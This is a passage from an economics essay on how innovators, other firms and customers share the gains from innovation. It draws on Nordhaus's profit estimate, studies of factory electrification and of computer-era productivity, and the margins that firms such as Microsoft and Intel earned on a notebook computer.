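Nordhaus gave reasons to expect internet companies to keep even less than the average innovator. New firms could enter easily, so imitators followed quickly. The online toy seller eToys had what sounded like a good idea, but the established chain Toys "R" Us could quickly copy it, and eToys went bankrupt. Information also costs a lot to produce but little to copy. Imitating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* once meant recruiting huge numbers of scholars and editors, but by 2004 some online encyclopedias were free. In a later version of the paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) blamed the bubble on the fallacy in the title. The name seems to refer to an alchemist who expects to get rich by turning lead into gold and forgets that this would make gold cheap.

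The same argument applies to AI companies' share prices, but Nordhaus was valuing a whole sector, and an investor who picks the right company can do much better than the sector.

### What an average can hide

The 2.2 percent figure is an average over very different industries. The NBER summary contrasts medicines, where strong patents may let producers keep a large fraction of the gains, with weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge for it. In farming, thousands of growers sell the same wheat, so a better seed soon makes wheat cheaper. AI could resemble any of these industries.

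A giant firm can also have little effect on the national average. Suppose one company created 2 percent of all the gains in the economy and kept 30 percent of what it created. That would add only 0.6 percentage points to the national figure, less than the uncertainty in Nordhaus's estimate, even though the company might be among the most valuable in the world.

Stock market data show how uneven the rewards are. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) estimated what 1.8 million American patents were worth to the companies that owned them. The patent office issues patents on Tuesdays, so they measured how each company's share price moved over the following three days, subtracted the wider market's movement, and estimated how much of the rest was due to the patent rather than noise. They multiplied that amount by about 2.3 because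 share prices already reflected investors' expectation that slightly more than half of all applications would succeed.

The median patent was worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars and the average was worth $10.4 million. The top 1 percent were worth more than $121 million each. When Amazon received a patent in 2001 on using customers' shopping carts to recommend other products, its shares rose 34 percent in two days, adding $900 million to its value.

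These figures measure what a patent is worth to its owner, not to everyone, so they cannot replace Nordhaus's estimate. Some of what a successful innovator earns also comes from its rivals rather than from a new gain. Kogan and colleagues found that a company's profits were 4.6 percent higher after five years when the value of its innovation was one standard deviation above the norm, and 3.8 percent lower when its competitors' innovation increased by the same amount.

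Nordhaus's method also attributes all measured productivity growth to innovators, including improvements that no company could have charged for. Some of these come from public research and others from experience, as at an ironworks in Horndal, Sweden, where productivity rose without any formal investment. If half of all growth came from such sources, innovators would have kept more than 4 percent of the gains from their own inventions. Errors in measuring productivity could also weaken its measured link with profits and make α look too small.

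Other errors make the innovators' share look too high. Official statistics have tended to overstate inflation, largely because they miss improvements in quality, so they understate the gains to customers. One estimate puts the overstatement at about 0.65 percentage points a year. Adding this to the productivity growth of about 1.3 percent in Nordhaus's data would cut the innovators' share from 2.2 percent to about 1.5 percent.

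### Counting the cost of research

Leaving out normal returns makes the largest difference to the figure. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, provide a way to estimate what is missing. They imagine that the United States stops all research and development for one year and then resumes the same projects. The country would save that year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of national income, but its income would be about 1.8 percent lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss is worth 36 percent of a year's income, so each dollar of research brings $13.30 of benefits.

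Because the calculation covers the whole economy, it includes failed projects as well as successful ones. Its main weakness is that it attributes all growth in income per person to research. Many inventions are useful only after firms buy new equipment, and counting that spending as a cost lowers the benefit to between $4 and $5.30 per dollar spent. Jones and Summers take about $5 as a conservative estimate, and say allowing for better health or overstated inflation could raise it to $10 or even $20.

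If innovators as a group only broke even, they would get back $1 of every $13.30, or about 8 percent of the gain. On the conservative estimate, they would get back 20 percent. These shares are rough, since governments and universities pay for some research without expecting to earn the money back, and much of the 20 percent would go to firms that invested in equipment. But they show that innovators may receive far more than 2.2 percent of the gain. Most of what they receive covers the cost of researchers, equipment and capital, and little is extra profit.

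Studies of individual firms suggest a larger share again. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen analysed American firms through 2015. By then, an extra dollar of research returned about four times as much to society as to the firm that spent it, up from three times in the 1980s. The firm therefore kept about a quarter of the return, including the normal return that Nordhaus leaves out. A quarter is probably too high because, as Jones and Summers point out, studies of this kind largely miss benefits that reach distant industries or lead to later inventions.

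Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, argues that the usual method also overstates what the firm gains. When an innovator takes customers from a rival, the method counts all of the rival's lost revenue as a gain to the innovator, without subtracting the cost of making the extra goods. Correcting this raises the ratio of social to private returns from 2.62 to 6.24, which cuts the firm's share from 38 to 16 percent. Most of the gap between the two returns comes from other firms learning from the invention. Before anyone else learns from it, the benefit of an innovation is on average only 14 to 26 percent larger than the innovator's own cost saving, depending on how Okumura measures markups.

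None of these later studies isolates profit above a normal return, so none updates Nordhaus's 2.2 percent estimate. They show that the share innovators keep depends on whether it includes the money that pays for research. Only profit above a normal return makes a company worth more to an investor than it cost to build, but all of a lab's revenue counts toward its ability to hire researchers and buy compute.

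### Large firms and rising markups

Nordhaus's data end in 2001, before several technology companies grew to their present size. Economists have since studied "superstar" firms, which take a growing share of sales while charging prices far above their costs. A firm's markup is the ratio of its price to the cost of making one more unit. Okumura cites estimates by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi that about half of American productivity growth between 1997 and 2015 came from sales shifting towards firms with high markups.

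A high markup does not prove that a firm keeps a large share of the gains from its inventions, because the markup may come from a well-known brand, a network effect or weak competition, and some of it may only cover the cost of research. Nordhaus counts margins as a reward for innovation only when they rise and fall with productivity growth, and American productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s. If margins rose during the slowdown, his regression could give a smaller α than before, even though large firms had become more profitable. An AI lab's future profits could be hard to interpret for the same reason, since they might come from a better model or from customers who find it too hard to switch.

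## Electrification: decades of delay, then gains for factories and households

Nordhaus's figures begin in 1948, too late to show how Americans divided the gains from electricity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Yet in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity driving machines in American factories. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In History News Network's summary of his argument, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

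The table gives figures from Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, with the two productivity measures rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour grew by 72 percent between 1919 and 1929, compared with 12 percent in the decade before, while total hours worked fell by 5 percent. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half. Economists now call a pattern like this, in which firms pay for a change well before it raises output, a productivity J-curve.

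Electricity was only part of the reason for the surge. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that David and later researchers credit it with a quarter to a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing output that extra labour and capital cannot explain.

### From one shaft to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned a metal shaft about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. More belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above, because owners built factories with several stories to keep the machines near the engine.

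The whole network of shafts and belts turned from morning until night, even if only a few machines were working. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. One breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory, and the holes for the belts helped fires spread. Machines stood in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work.

Early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This let the mill use power from a dam upriver.

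Under group drive, manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. By 1892 General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops. A manufacturer could run one workshop while the others stood idle, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the coal savings reduced that cost by less than 1 percent.

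Unit drive put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. Manufacturers could then place machines in the order of the work, so that materials did not double back. With the belts gone, overhead cranes could reach any part of the room. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so they could be lighter and have skylights. Because no machine had to stand near an engine or under a shaft, the whole process could be spread over a single storey. Group drive had already given some of this freedom, though each group of machines still had to line up under its own shaft. A wheel maker in Connecticut used group drive in 1897 to build a factory with six wings.

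Manufacturers who adopted unit drive often reported 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These reports came from engineering meetings, where satisfied owners were probably more likely to speak. The superintendent of one locomotive works said that electric drive would have been worth installing even if it had used several times as much power.

Several obstacles slowed the adoption of unit drive. Each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest work, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive. The cheapest and simplest motors ran on alternating current, and their speed was hard to vary. Toolmakers also designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive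 for many uses in 1926. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common arrangement only around the 1920s.

### Equipment makers

Edison helped start the electricity industry but lost control of his company within ten years of first selling power. His stations supplied direct current, which was expensive to send over long distances. Nikola Tesla invented an alternating-current motor in 1888, and Westinghouse began selling it four years later. After the Niagara Falls plant opened in 1895, utilities increasingly supplied alternating current. Edison fits Teece's account of innovators who commit to one design before the industry settles on another well.

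In 1892 the banker J. P. Morgan combined Edison's company with its rival Thomson-Houston to form General Electric. The new company dropped Edison's name, and Charles Coffin of Thomson-Houston, a former shoe manufacturer, became its president. According to Chest of Books' *Electrical Machinery*, a critical early account, the merged companies controlled about half of all American electrical patents and more than half of the valuable ones. Supporters of the merger replied that General Electric was not a monopoly because Westinghouse still competed with it. According to Schenectady History, New York agreed to cut its tax on capital from 0.125 to 0.05 percent at General Electric's request before the company formally existed, which reduced the state's share of any gains.

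In 1896 General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to use each other's patents, ending more than three hundred lawsuits between them, according to Tesla Universe's *General Electric*. They valued General Electric's contribution at 62.5 percent of the pool and Westinghouse's at 37.5 percent. Each company paid a royalty if its use of the patents exceeded its share, according to a notice of the time reproduced by Tesla Universe.

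If General Electric's products came to account for 70 percent of all use of the patents, the company would owe a royalty on the extra 7.5 percent, and Westinghouse would receive part of the income from any further growth. Each company therefore had less to gain from cutting prices to win the other's customers. Tesla Universe's *Outlook for Electricity*, an article from May 1896, insisted that the two had not formed a trust and would stay rivals, which is compatible with weaker competition on price. A year earlier, New York Commercial Bulletin's *Patent Wrongs* had described the negotiations as a way to prolong expiring patents in practice, because the companies would help each other defend patents on improvements to the original devices.

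The percentages reflect how the companies valued their patents, not what either company earned or how much of a motor's price was rent.

### Power companies

A power station has to be large enough for its busiest hour, which for the early companies came in the evening, when people turned on their lights. Suppose a station has fixed costs of $100 a day and supplies 1,000 kilowatts for four hours. The fixed cost is then 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If factories also use 1,000 kilowatts for eight hours during the day, it falls to about 0.8 cents. Edison's company encouraged the use of motors for this reason.

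The steam turbine made large stations cheaper still, but only for a company with enough customers to use their output. Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago power company, bought up small utilities and joined their markets into one system. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and installing them for free. Factories gradually stopped making their own power. On-site generators powered 64 percent of motor capacity in manufacturing in 1909, but by 1919 utilities powered 57 percent. Devine notes that utilities had less success with firms that already owned generators than with firms building new plants.

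Utilities did not keep all the savings from larger stations. Insull had called for state regulation in 1898, and in 1907 states began setting up commissions to control electricity prices. A company usually got a local monopoly, and the commission let it charge enough to cover its costs plus a set return on the money invested in its plant.

Suppose a utility has $10 million of plant, running costs of $1 million a year and an allowed return of 7 percent, and sells 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. Ignoring depreciation, it may charge 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If better turbines halve its running costs at no extra expense, it keeps the $500,000 a year it saves until the commission next reviews the price and lowers it to 1.2 cents. In Nordhaus's terms, the regulator decides how fast the innovator's share decays. After the review, the company can raise its profit only by investing in more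 plant, so regulation limited utilities' profit margins while rewarding them for expanding.

Holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, found a way to earn much more. Suppose a utility with $100 million of plant has raised $50 million from bonds that pay 5 percent, $30 million from non-voting shares that pay 6 percent, and $20 million from voting shares. A holding company buys half the voting shares for $10 million, which it raises in the same proportions. Its own voting shares cost only $2 million, so a promoter can buy half of them for $1 million and control $100 million of plant.

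If the utility earns the permitted 7 percent, it has $2.7 million left for its voting shareholders, and half goes to the holding company. After the holding company pays its own bondholders and non-voting shareholders, its voting shareholders earn $920,000, a return of 46 percent. The regulator limits the return on the plant, but not on the shares at the top of the pyramid. The same structure magnifies losses. If the utility's earnings fall by a third, the holding company receives about $180,000, which is less than the $250,000 it owes its bondholders.

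Insull's main holding company, Middle West Utilities, went into receivership in 1932, during the Great Depression, and Congress restricted pyramids of holding companies in 1935. Many investors in the holding companies' shares and bonds lost their money, but the power stations kept running, and customers gained from the system that investors had paid for.

### Factories and their workers

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) measured how cheap electricity affected factories. Well-run factories may have adopted electricity sooner, so to separate its effect from that of good management, the study used two facts about early electricity use and supply. Industries such as iron and flour milling used far more power than others, so they had more to gain from electricity. And electricity was cheap mainly near hydropower plants, because sending it over long distances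 was expensive or impossible.

The study used data on 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940, and identified which areas had a large hydropower plant within 70 kilometres. If iron foundries pulled ahead of light industries by more in those areas than elsewhere, it attributed the difference to electricity. This comparison excludes the effects of anything that helped an industry everywhere or every industry in one area.

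Near hydropower, output per worker grew 4 percent more by 1900 in an industry that used a lot of energy (75th percentile) than in one that used little (25th percentile). The gap reached about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no such gap in 1880, before factories had electricity, which supports the method. The 1900 figure is less secure because the locations of the hydropower plants come from a 1912 map. Using only plants that existed in 1900 gave much noisier results, but still showed gains by 1920.

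How these gains were divided depended on firm size. Where firms were small in 1890, output and employment grew strongly. Where firms were large, output per worker rose quickly, but output grew less and employment grew little or not at all. Fiszbein and colleagues think large firms responded to cheaper power by raising their markups instead of expanding. They could not test this directly because the census recorded the value of factories' sales but not the quantity sold.

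Small firms showed no significant rise in output per worker until 1940, which may partly be because output was measured in dollars. If competition forced a factory to cut its prices as it made more goods per worker, its output per worker in dollars might not change. The data may therefore understate the gains where customers received the most.

Damron used records of individual factories, which are rare for this period, to follow 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Each mill's results after it electrified can be compared with its own earlier results and with those of mills that had not switched. Electrifying raised output per worker by about 10 percent. Mills also installed more spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain.

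The best-paid men in these mills earned about 4.5 percent more after electrification and the best-paid women about 3 percent more. The lowest wages did not change, perhaps because the mills needed fewer people to carry materials. Some of the extra output may have come from harder work, since textile workers complained in the 1920s that managers were making them tend more machines.

Workers in other industries may have done better. Damron matched 1,140 other factories between 1915 and 1920. In those that electrified, average pay rose by about 17 percent and output per worker by about 25 percent. Labour's share of output fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. Only about one factory in eight electrified in those years, so these estimates are less precise.

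Neither study records what it cost to electrify a factory, so we can't calculate owners' return on the investment. Both compare some factories with others in the same year. If electrification made cloth cheaper nationwide, every mill would have faced the lower price, so neither estimate would include the gain to people who bought cloth.

### Households

The share of American homes with electric service rose from about 8 percent in 1907 to about 68 percent in 1930. The average price households paid for electricity fell from roughly 16 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1902 to about 6 cents in 1930, even though consumer prices in general about doubled.

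Suppose a household bought 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year at 16 cents each, then 500 a year after the price fell to 6 cents. Its annual bill would fall from $32 to $30, so the power company would receive slightly less from it. The household would save $20 on the 200 kilowatt-hours it was already buying. It would value the other 300 at between 6 and 16 cents each, or about 5 cents more than the price on average, which adds another $15. The household would be $35 a year better off, but this gain would not appear in any company's accounts.

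Most farm households missed this gain. Only about 10 percent of farms had electricity in 1930, because running a line to scattered customers cost far more per customer than wiring a city street.

### Why the delay lasted so long

David argued that manufacturers got the full benefit of electricity only after they had redesigned their factories, which took decades. Damron found some support for this in the cotton mills. Mills that used only electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1 percent more, a difference that could easily be chance. But this comparison does not follow the same mills over time, and many of the all-electric mills were new, so they may have been more productive for other reasons.

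Fiszbein and colleagues argue that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity. They agree that factories reorganised, but find that the changes came within about ten years wherever power was cheap. Near hydropower, industries that used a lot of power installed more capital per worker and employed fewer craftsmen and more production workers. They also point to a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, that ran on hydroelectric power by 1894. General Electric made special motors for it, reportedly at least six times as powerful as any the company had built before.

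They also explain why earlier researchers saw a longer delay. A comparison of industries across the whole country that ignores location shows significant gains only in 1930. Most factories were too far from cheap power to benefit before then, so the national average hid the early gains of the factories close to it.

This does not rule out David's explanation. The data are ten years apart, so a factory that needed eight years to learn how to use electricity would look much like one that adapted at once. The gap grew from 4 percent in 1900 to 11 percent in 1920, which could mean that more factories were getting power or that those with power were learning to use it better. The method also leaves out any improvement that reached all industries and places at the same time, so it cannot explain the national surge of the 1920s. David himself thought the supply of power mattered. He and Gavin Wright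 argued that British productivity growth lagged behind America's in the 1920s partly because British industrial districts lacked cheap electricity from utilities.

There is less evidence on patents. Fiszbein and colleagues found that 10 percent of manufacturing patents mentioned electricity by 1895, which they take as a sign that many of the necessary inventions already existed. But a factory could not freely use an invention that General Electric or Westinghouse controlled, and none of these studies measures how much the patent pool added to the price of a motor.

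Damron found that steam-powered mills were more likely to switch to electricity than water-powered mills, whose power cost very little once the wheel was in place. A mill's productivity before switching did not affect when it switched. Large mills switched sooner than small ones, probably because they could spread the cost over more output. Companies were also much more likely to use electricity than factories with a single owner, mostly because they had more capital.

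New cotton mills had no old equipment to abandon, and after 1915 most of them started with electricity. Of the 136 that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use it. Three of the 19 had bought an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. The cotton industry was moving from New England to the South in these years, so the South had more new mills. By 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills, but only 41 percent in Massachusetts.

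## Computers: a delayed gain and two very profitable suppliers

The gains from computers were also slow to appear. American firms had been buying computers for about thirty years when the economist Robert Solow wrote, in *We'd better watch out* (1987), that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power*, Baily and Gordon (1988) reported that annual growth in output per hour in American businesses outside farming was more than 1.5 percentage points lower between 1973 and 1987 than between 1948 and 1973.

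Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. If computers did little for productivity, adopters and their customers had little gain to share, and the computer makers profited at their buyers' expense.

### Why the gains were hard to see

Computers may have been too small a part of the economy to add much to growth. Economists estimate what an input adds to growth by multiplying its growth rate by its share of income. In the first half of the 1990s, the stock of computer hardware in American business grew by about 17 percent a year but earned only 1.4 percent of business income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Oliner and Sichel (2000) made this calculation in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* and concluded that expectations had been unrealistic and there had never been a puzzle.

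Much of that income only offset the computers' rapid loss of value and did not enrich the firms that owned them. In 1997, a personal computer had to earn about 68 cents a year for each dollar invested. Of this, about 30 cents covered depreciation, 34 cents covered the fall in computer prices, and 4 cents was the ordinary return on capital.

Errors in the statistics are another possibility. A bank that installs cash machines lets its customers withdraw money at midnight, but if they make the same number of withdrawals as before, its measured output may not change. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) also reviews some critics' complaint that official price indexes exaggerated how much computing power firms had bought, because the indexes treat a faster machine as more computer for the money.

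Firms may also have needed time to adapt to computers, as factories did with electric motors. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002) cite figures showing that company-wide software linking accounts, orders and stock took 21 months to install on average, and that the benefits began after about 31 months. Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve treated each purchase of computers as a disruption to the firm's normal work, and calculated that computers had been reducing growth since the mid-1970s. Oliner and Sichel thought his method exaggerated the cost of the transition, because it implies that spending on training and support drops sharply once the buying boom ends, while old systems need constant attention.

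The most pessimistic explanation is that computers mostly moved customers from one firm to another. Suppose two booksellers each spend $1 million on a website, but their combined sales and their prices stay the same. Together they are $2 million worse off, although each would have lost even more if only its rival had gone online. Their suppliers earn revenue, but the only value created is the convenience of ordering from home, which is largely missing from the statistics.

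### The revival after 1995

Growth in output per hour rose from 1.53 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.57 percent in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel attributed 0.45 percentage points of the increase to firms' growing use of information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communication equipment. Another 0.26 points came from greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them. Together these explain about two thirds of the increase.

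The 0.45 points do not show whether computers paid off, because the method assumes that every kind of capital earns the same net return. Comparing industries gives a better test. Stiroh (2001), in *Investing in Information Technology*, sorted American industries by the IT share of their capital in 1995, before the revival, so that a later boom could not have caused the purchases. The table shows annual growth in output per worker, weighted by employment.

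| Industries | Number | 1987–95 (%) | 1995–99 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of IT | 2 | 8.2 | 11.9 | +3.7 |
| Heavy users of IT | 26 | 1.2 | 2.6 | +1.4 |
| All others | 29 | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 |

Retailers don't make computers, but growth in their output per worker rose from 0.97 to 3.03 percent a year, according to Stiroh's *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?* (2001). If they had only been taking customers from one another, output per worker in retailing as a whole would not have risen. A fuller version of the analysis, *Information technology and the U.S. productivity revival* (2001), traced virtually all of the national acceleration in productivity to the industries that made IT or used it most.

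Some of the gain may still have come from the boom of the late 1990s, when busy firms got more out of their staff. The economist Robert Gordon adjusted for this and attributed the entire revival to the making of computers, finding no improvement in the trend elsewhere. Stiroh replied to this kind of argument that a boom could explain his results only if it had favoured exactly the industries that had bought the most IT. Four years of data were too few to separate a trend from a boom with any confidence, but Stiroh's pattern is hard to explain if using computers did nothing for productivity.

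The split of productivity gains between makers and users of computers does not show who earned the money. The split depends partly on the price index, because if statisticians decide computer prices fell faster, they count more output for makers and more input for users. This shifts measured productivity from users to makers without changing the total. And a chip maker that doubles its output per worker while halving its prices has passed the gain to its buyers.

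Intel, the largest chip maker, raised its average profit from 20 percent of sales in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99, even though chip prices fell faster in the later years. Oliner and Sichel cite this as a sign that Intel's costs were falling quickly. The higher margin also shows that competition did not force Intel to pass all of its savings on to customers.

### Reorganisation was the larger investment

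Returns from computers appeared in the data for individual firms before they appeared in the national figures. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Comparing changes over one year, they found that computers brought roughly the normal return on an investment. The contribution was up to five times as large when they compared changes over five to seven years.

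Computers do not get better with age, so something else must have been building up alongside them, most likely reorganisation. Computerworld reported figures Brynjolfsson had presented for a typical software project of about $20 million: $0.8 million for hardware, $3.2 million for software, $9.3 million for redesigning and testing the work, and $7.5 million for labour, travel and training. About four fifths of the money therefore went on changing how people worked.

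Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, describe how hard it was for a large medical manufacturer, which they call MacroMed, to change how its people worked. The company bought flexible computer-controlled machinery to make more varieties of its products. At the same time it stopped paying workers by the piece, let them schedule the machines and encouraged more teamwork. But the workers kept many habits that suited the old machines. One said that the key to productivity was never to stop a machine to change products, which defeated the purpose of the new equipment. Managers eventually moved the machines to a new site with young staff who had not learned the old routines. Productivity rose so much that they had the factory windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in.

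The statistical evidence could overstate the gains from computers, because well-run firms may buy more of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the estimated effect of IT fell by about half when they allowed for lasting differences between firms. They attributed the half that disappeared to good organisation, which changes slowly. But some of it could be the effect of good management that would have raised productivity without computers. One study found that factories with advanced machinery were often more productive even before they installed it.

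Firms that combined IT with decentralised decision-making did best. Those in the top half for both were on average 5 percent more productive than firms in the top half for only one.

### The productivity J-curve

When firms spend money on reorganising, they build intangible capital such as processes, skills and software, most of which official statistics do not count as investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* that leaving it out makes productivity look too low at first and too high later.

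Suppose a company with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. It installs computers, whose cost we can ignore, and for two years takes 10 workers off production to redesign processes and train their colleagues. Sales fall to $9 million a year, but the 10 workers produce new methods and skills worth $1 million a year. In the third year everyone returns to production, and the new methods add $600,000 a year to sales.

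| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Sales ($ million a year) | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| Uncounted investment ($ million a year) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Measured efficiency (before = 100) | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| Efficiency with the new methods counted | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Statisticians first record a 10 percent fall in efficiency because they don't count part of what the company produces. Later they record efficiency 6 percent above its starting level because they don't count an asset the company is using. Plotted over time, measured efficiency falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

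The company needs three years and four months of extra sales to recover its $2 million investment. Someone who looked only at the later years would mistake the extra $600,000 a year for a windfall from computers, when much of it was repaying that investment.

For a whole economy, the correction depends on how fast the uncounted investment is growing. If η (eta) is its share of total output, then, for growth in efficiency:

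true growth = (1 − η) × measured growth + η × (growth of uncounted investment − growth of capital)

Suppose η is 10 percent and capital grows by 5 percent a year. Early on, uncounted investment grows by 20 percent a year, and measured efficiency grows by 1 percent while true efficiency grows by 2.4 percent. Later, uncounted investment stops growing, and measured efficiency grows by 2 percent while true efficiency grows by only 1.3 percent.

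Correcting for the intangible capital that goes with hardware and software raises American efficiency at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official level. Most of the difference comes from software. In a 2022 talk also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson put the gap for 2016 at 12.4 percent for software and 3.7 percent for hardware. Research and development also creates assets that go uncounted, but firms have increased their research spending so steadily for decades that the two errors nearly cancel.

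These estimates are based on share prices. If investors value a company at more than its counted assets are worth, the method treats the excess as intangible capital. Earlier work had found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of $4, and the calculation uses $10. Syverson also tried values as low as $2, which give smaller corrections. Share prices also include profits that investors expect from market power, for example when a company's customers cannot leave. The method would treat these profits as intangible capital too, so it cannot separate them from returns on reorganisation.

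*Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology* found evidence consistent with the same pattern in American industry data, which does not depend on the stock market. Industries' efficiency tended to fall while they were investing in IT and to rise after a long lag. The International Center for Law & Economics notes in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that flat national figures on AI fit both a J-curve and a technology with modest effects.

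### The slowdown after 2004

The revival lasted about ten years. Growth in output per hour in American business then fell from about 3 percent a year to little more than 1 percent. Manufacturing, wholesaling and retailing, which had all done well in the 1990s, accounted for more than four fifths of the decline. A few years after the dot-com crash, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh had projected growth of about 2.4 percent a year for the following decade.

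The J-curve cannot explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. Errors in the statistics could produce a slowdown only if they had grown worse around that time, and Syverson finds that correcting for intangible capital makes the slowdown larger. Growth also fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, by 0.9 percentage points a year on average. A plausible explanation is that firms such as retailers reorganised once around computers, and the improvement ended when most of them had done it.

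Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, doubted that computers had done as much for their users as the 1990s figures suggested. In American manufacturing, excluding the industries that make computers, they found little sign after the late 1990s that heavy users of IT were raising output per worker faster than other industries. Where output per worker did rise, output was falling and employment was falling even faster. An industry whose costs have dropped should normally sell more, so the falling output is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers transformed these industries. But the study covers only manufacturing, and much of the productivity revival took place in shops and warehouses.

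### Adopters who kept an advantage

Some adopters gained a lot from computers, whatever happened to the national average. Baxter, a hospital supplier, spent $30 million on a system that let hospitals order electronically, and about $3 million a year to run it. The system saved $10 million to $15 million a year, so Baxter recovered its investment in roughly two and a half to four and a half years. Its managers thought the extra sales to the 5,500 hospitals that had installed the system were worth even more than the savings. The hospitals gained too, because they could keep less stock and were less likely to run out. Later versions let hospitals order from other suppliers as well.

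Dell used the internet to sell computers directly to buyers and built each one to order, which gave it a cost advantage of as much as 10 percent over its rivals. It could sell a machine with a new Intel chip within seven days of the chip's release, while some competitors needed eight weeks or more. The prices of many components were falling by 3 to 4 percent a month, so parts bought seven weeks too early cost about 5 to 6 percent more than necessary. Part of Dell's advantage came from cutting out wholesalers and shops, so some of its savings were income that those firms lost.

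Other systems mostly benefited customers. Procter & Gamble, which makes soap and detergent, arranged to receive sales data straight from store checkouts and restocked the retailers' shelves daily. This replaced a wasteful cycle in which retailers bought huge quantities during promotions and then nothing for weeks. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that shoppers got lower prices and more variety, but not how much of the gain the companies kept.

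Software that a firm writes for itself may protect the firm best, because competitors cannot buy it. James Bessen's *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020) found that industries whose firms relied more on such software became more concentrated, and that it could account for most of the rise in concentration across the American economy. Any shop could buy barcode scanners, for example, but Walmart built systems that connected its scanners to its warehouses and suppliers, and spread the cost over thousands of stores.

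Bessen's result concerns sales rather than profits, and a retailer can win customers by passing most of its savings on to them. But the result suggests that the leaders' advantage can last much longer than the six months or a year in the translation example.

### Who profited from the personal computer

IBM set the standard for the personal computer but did not keep most of the profit. It launched its machine in 1981 with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Microsoft could still license the system to other manufacturers, and compatible computers soon appeared. Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden (2009), in *Who Profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains?*, say that Microsoft and Intel took control of the key standards from IBM in the late 1980s.

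They estimated who earned what from one notebook, the HP nc6230, released in 2005. They used an engineering firm's list of the notebook's 2,196 parts and their prices, and multiplied the price of each major part by its supplier's gross margin. HP kept $333 of the $1,189 wholesale price as gross profit, or about 28 percent. Microsoft and Intel together kept $214, or 18 percent. All the other suppliers shared about 16 percent, and the remaining 38 percent covered the direct cost of making the parts.

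HP appears to have done best on gross profit, but that profit must also cover research, marketing and administration. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after those costs. Dedrick and colleagues compared both measures for the companies in the notebook's supply chain, using company-wide figures.

| Company | Part of the notebook | Gross margin (%) | Operating margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
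| Microsoft | Operating system | 84.8 | 36.6 |
| Intel | Processor and related chips | 59.4 | 31.1 |
| Texas Instruments | Controller chips | 48.8 | 20.8 |
| Samsung | Memory | 31.5 | 9.4 |
| Best Buy | Retail sale | 25.0 | 5.3 |
| HP | Design, brand and coordination | 23.4 | 4.0 |
| Fujitsu | Hard drive | 26.5 | 3.8 |

The average operating margin across 270 large electronics companies in 2004 was 11.5 percent. Dedrick and colleagues treated anything up to 25 percent as normal, and only Microsoft and Intel were above that.

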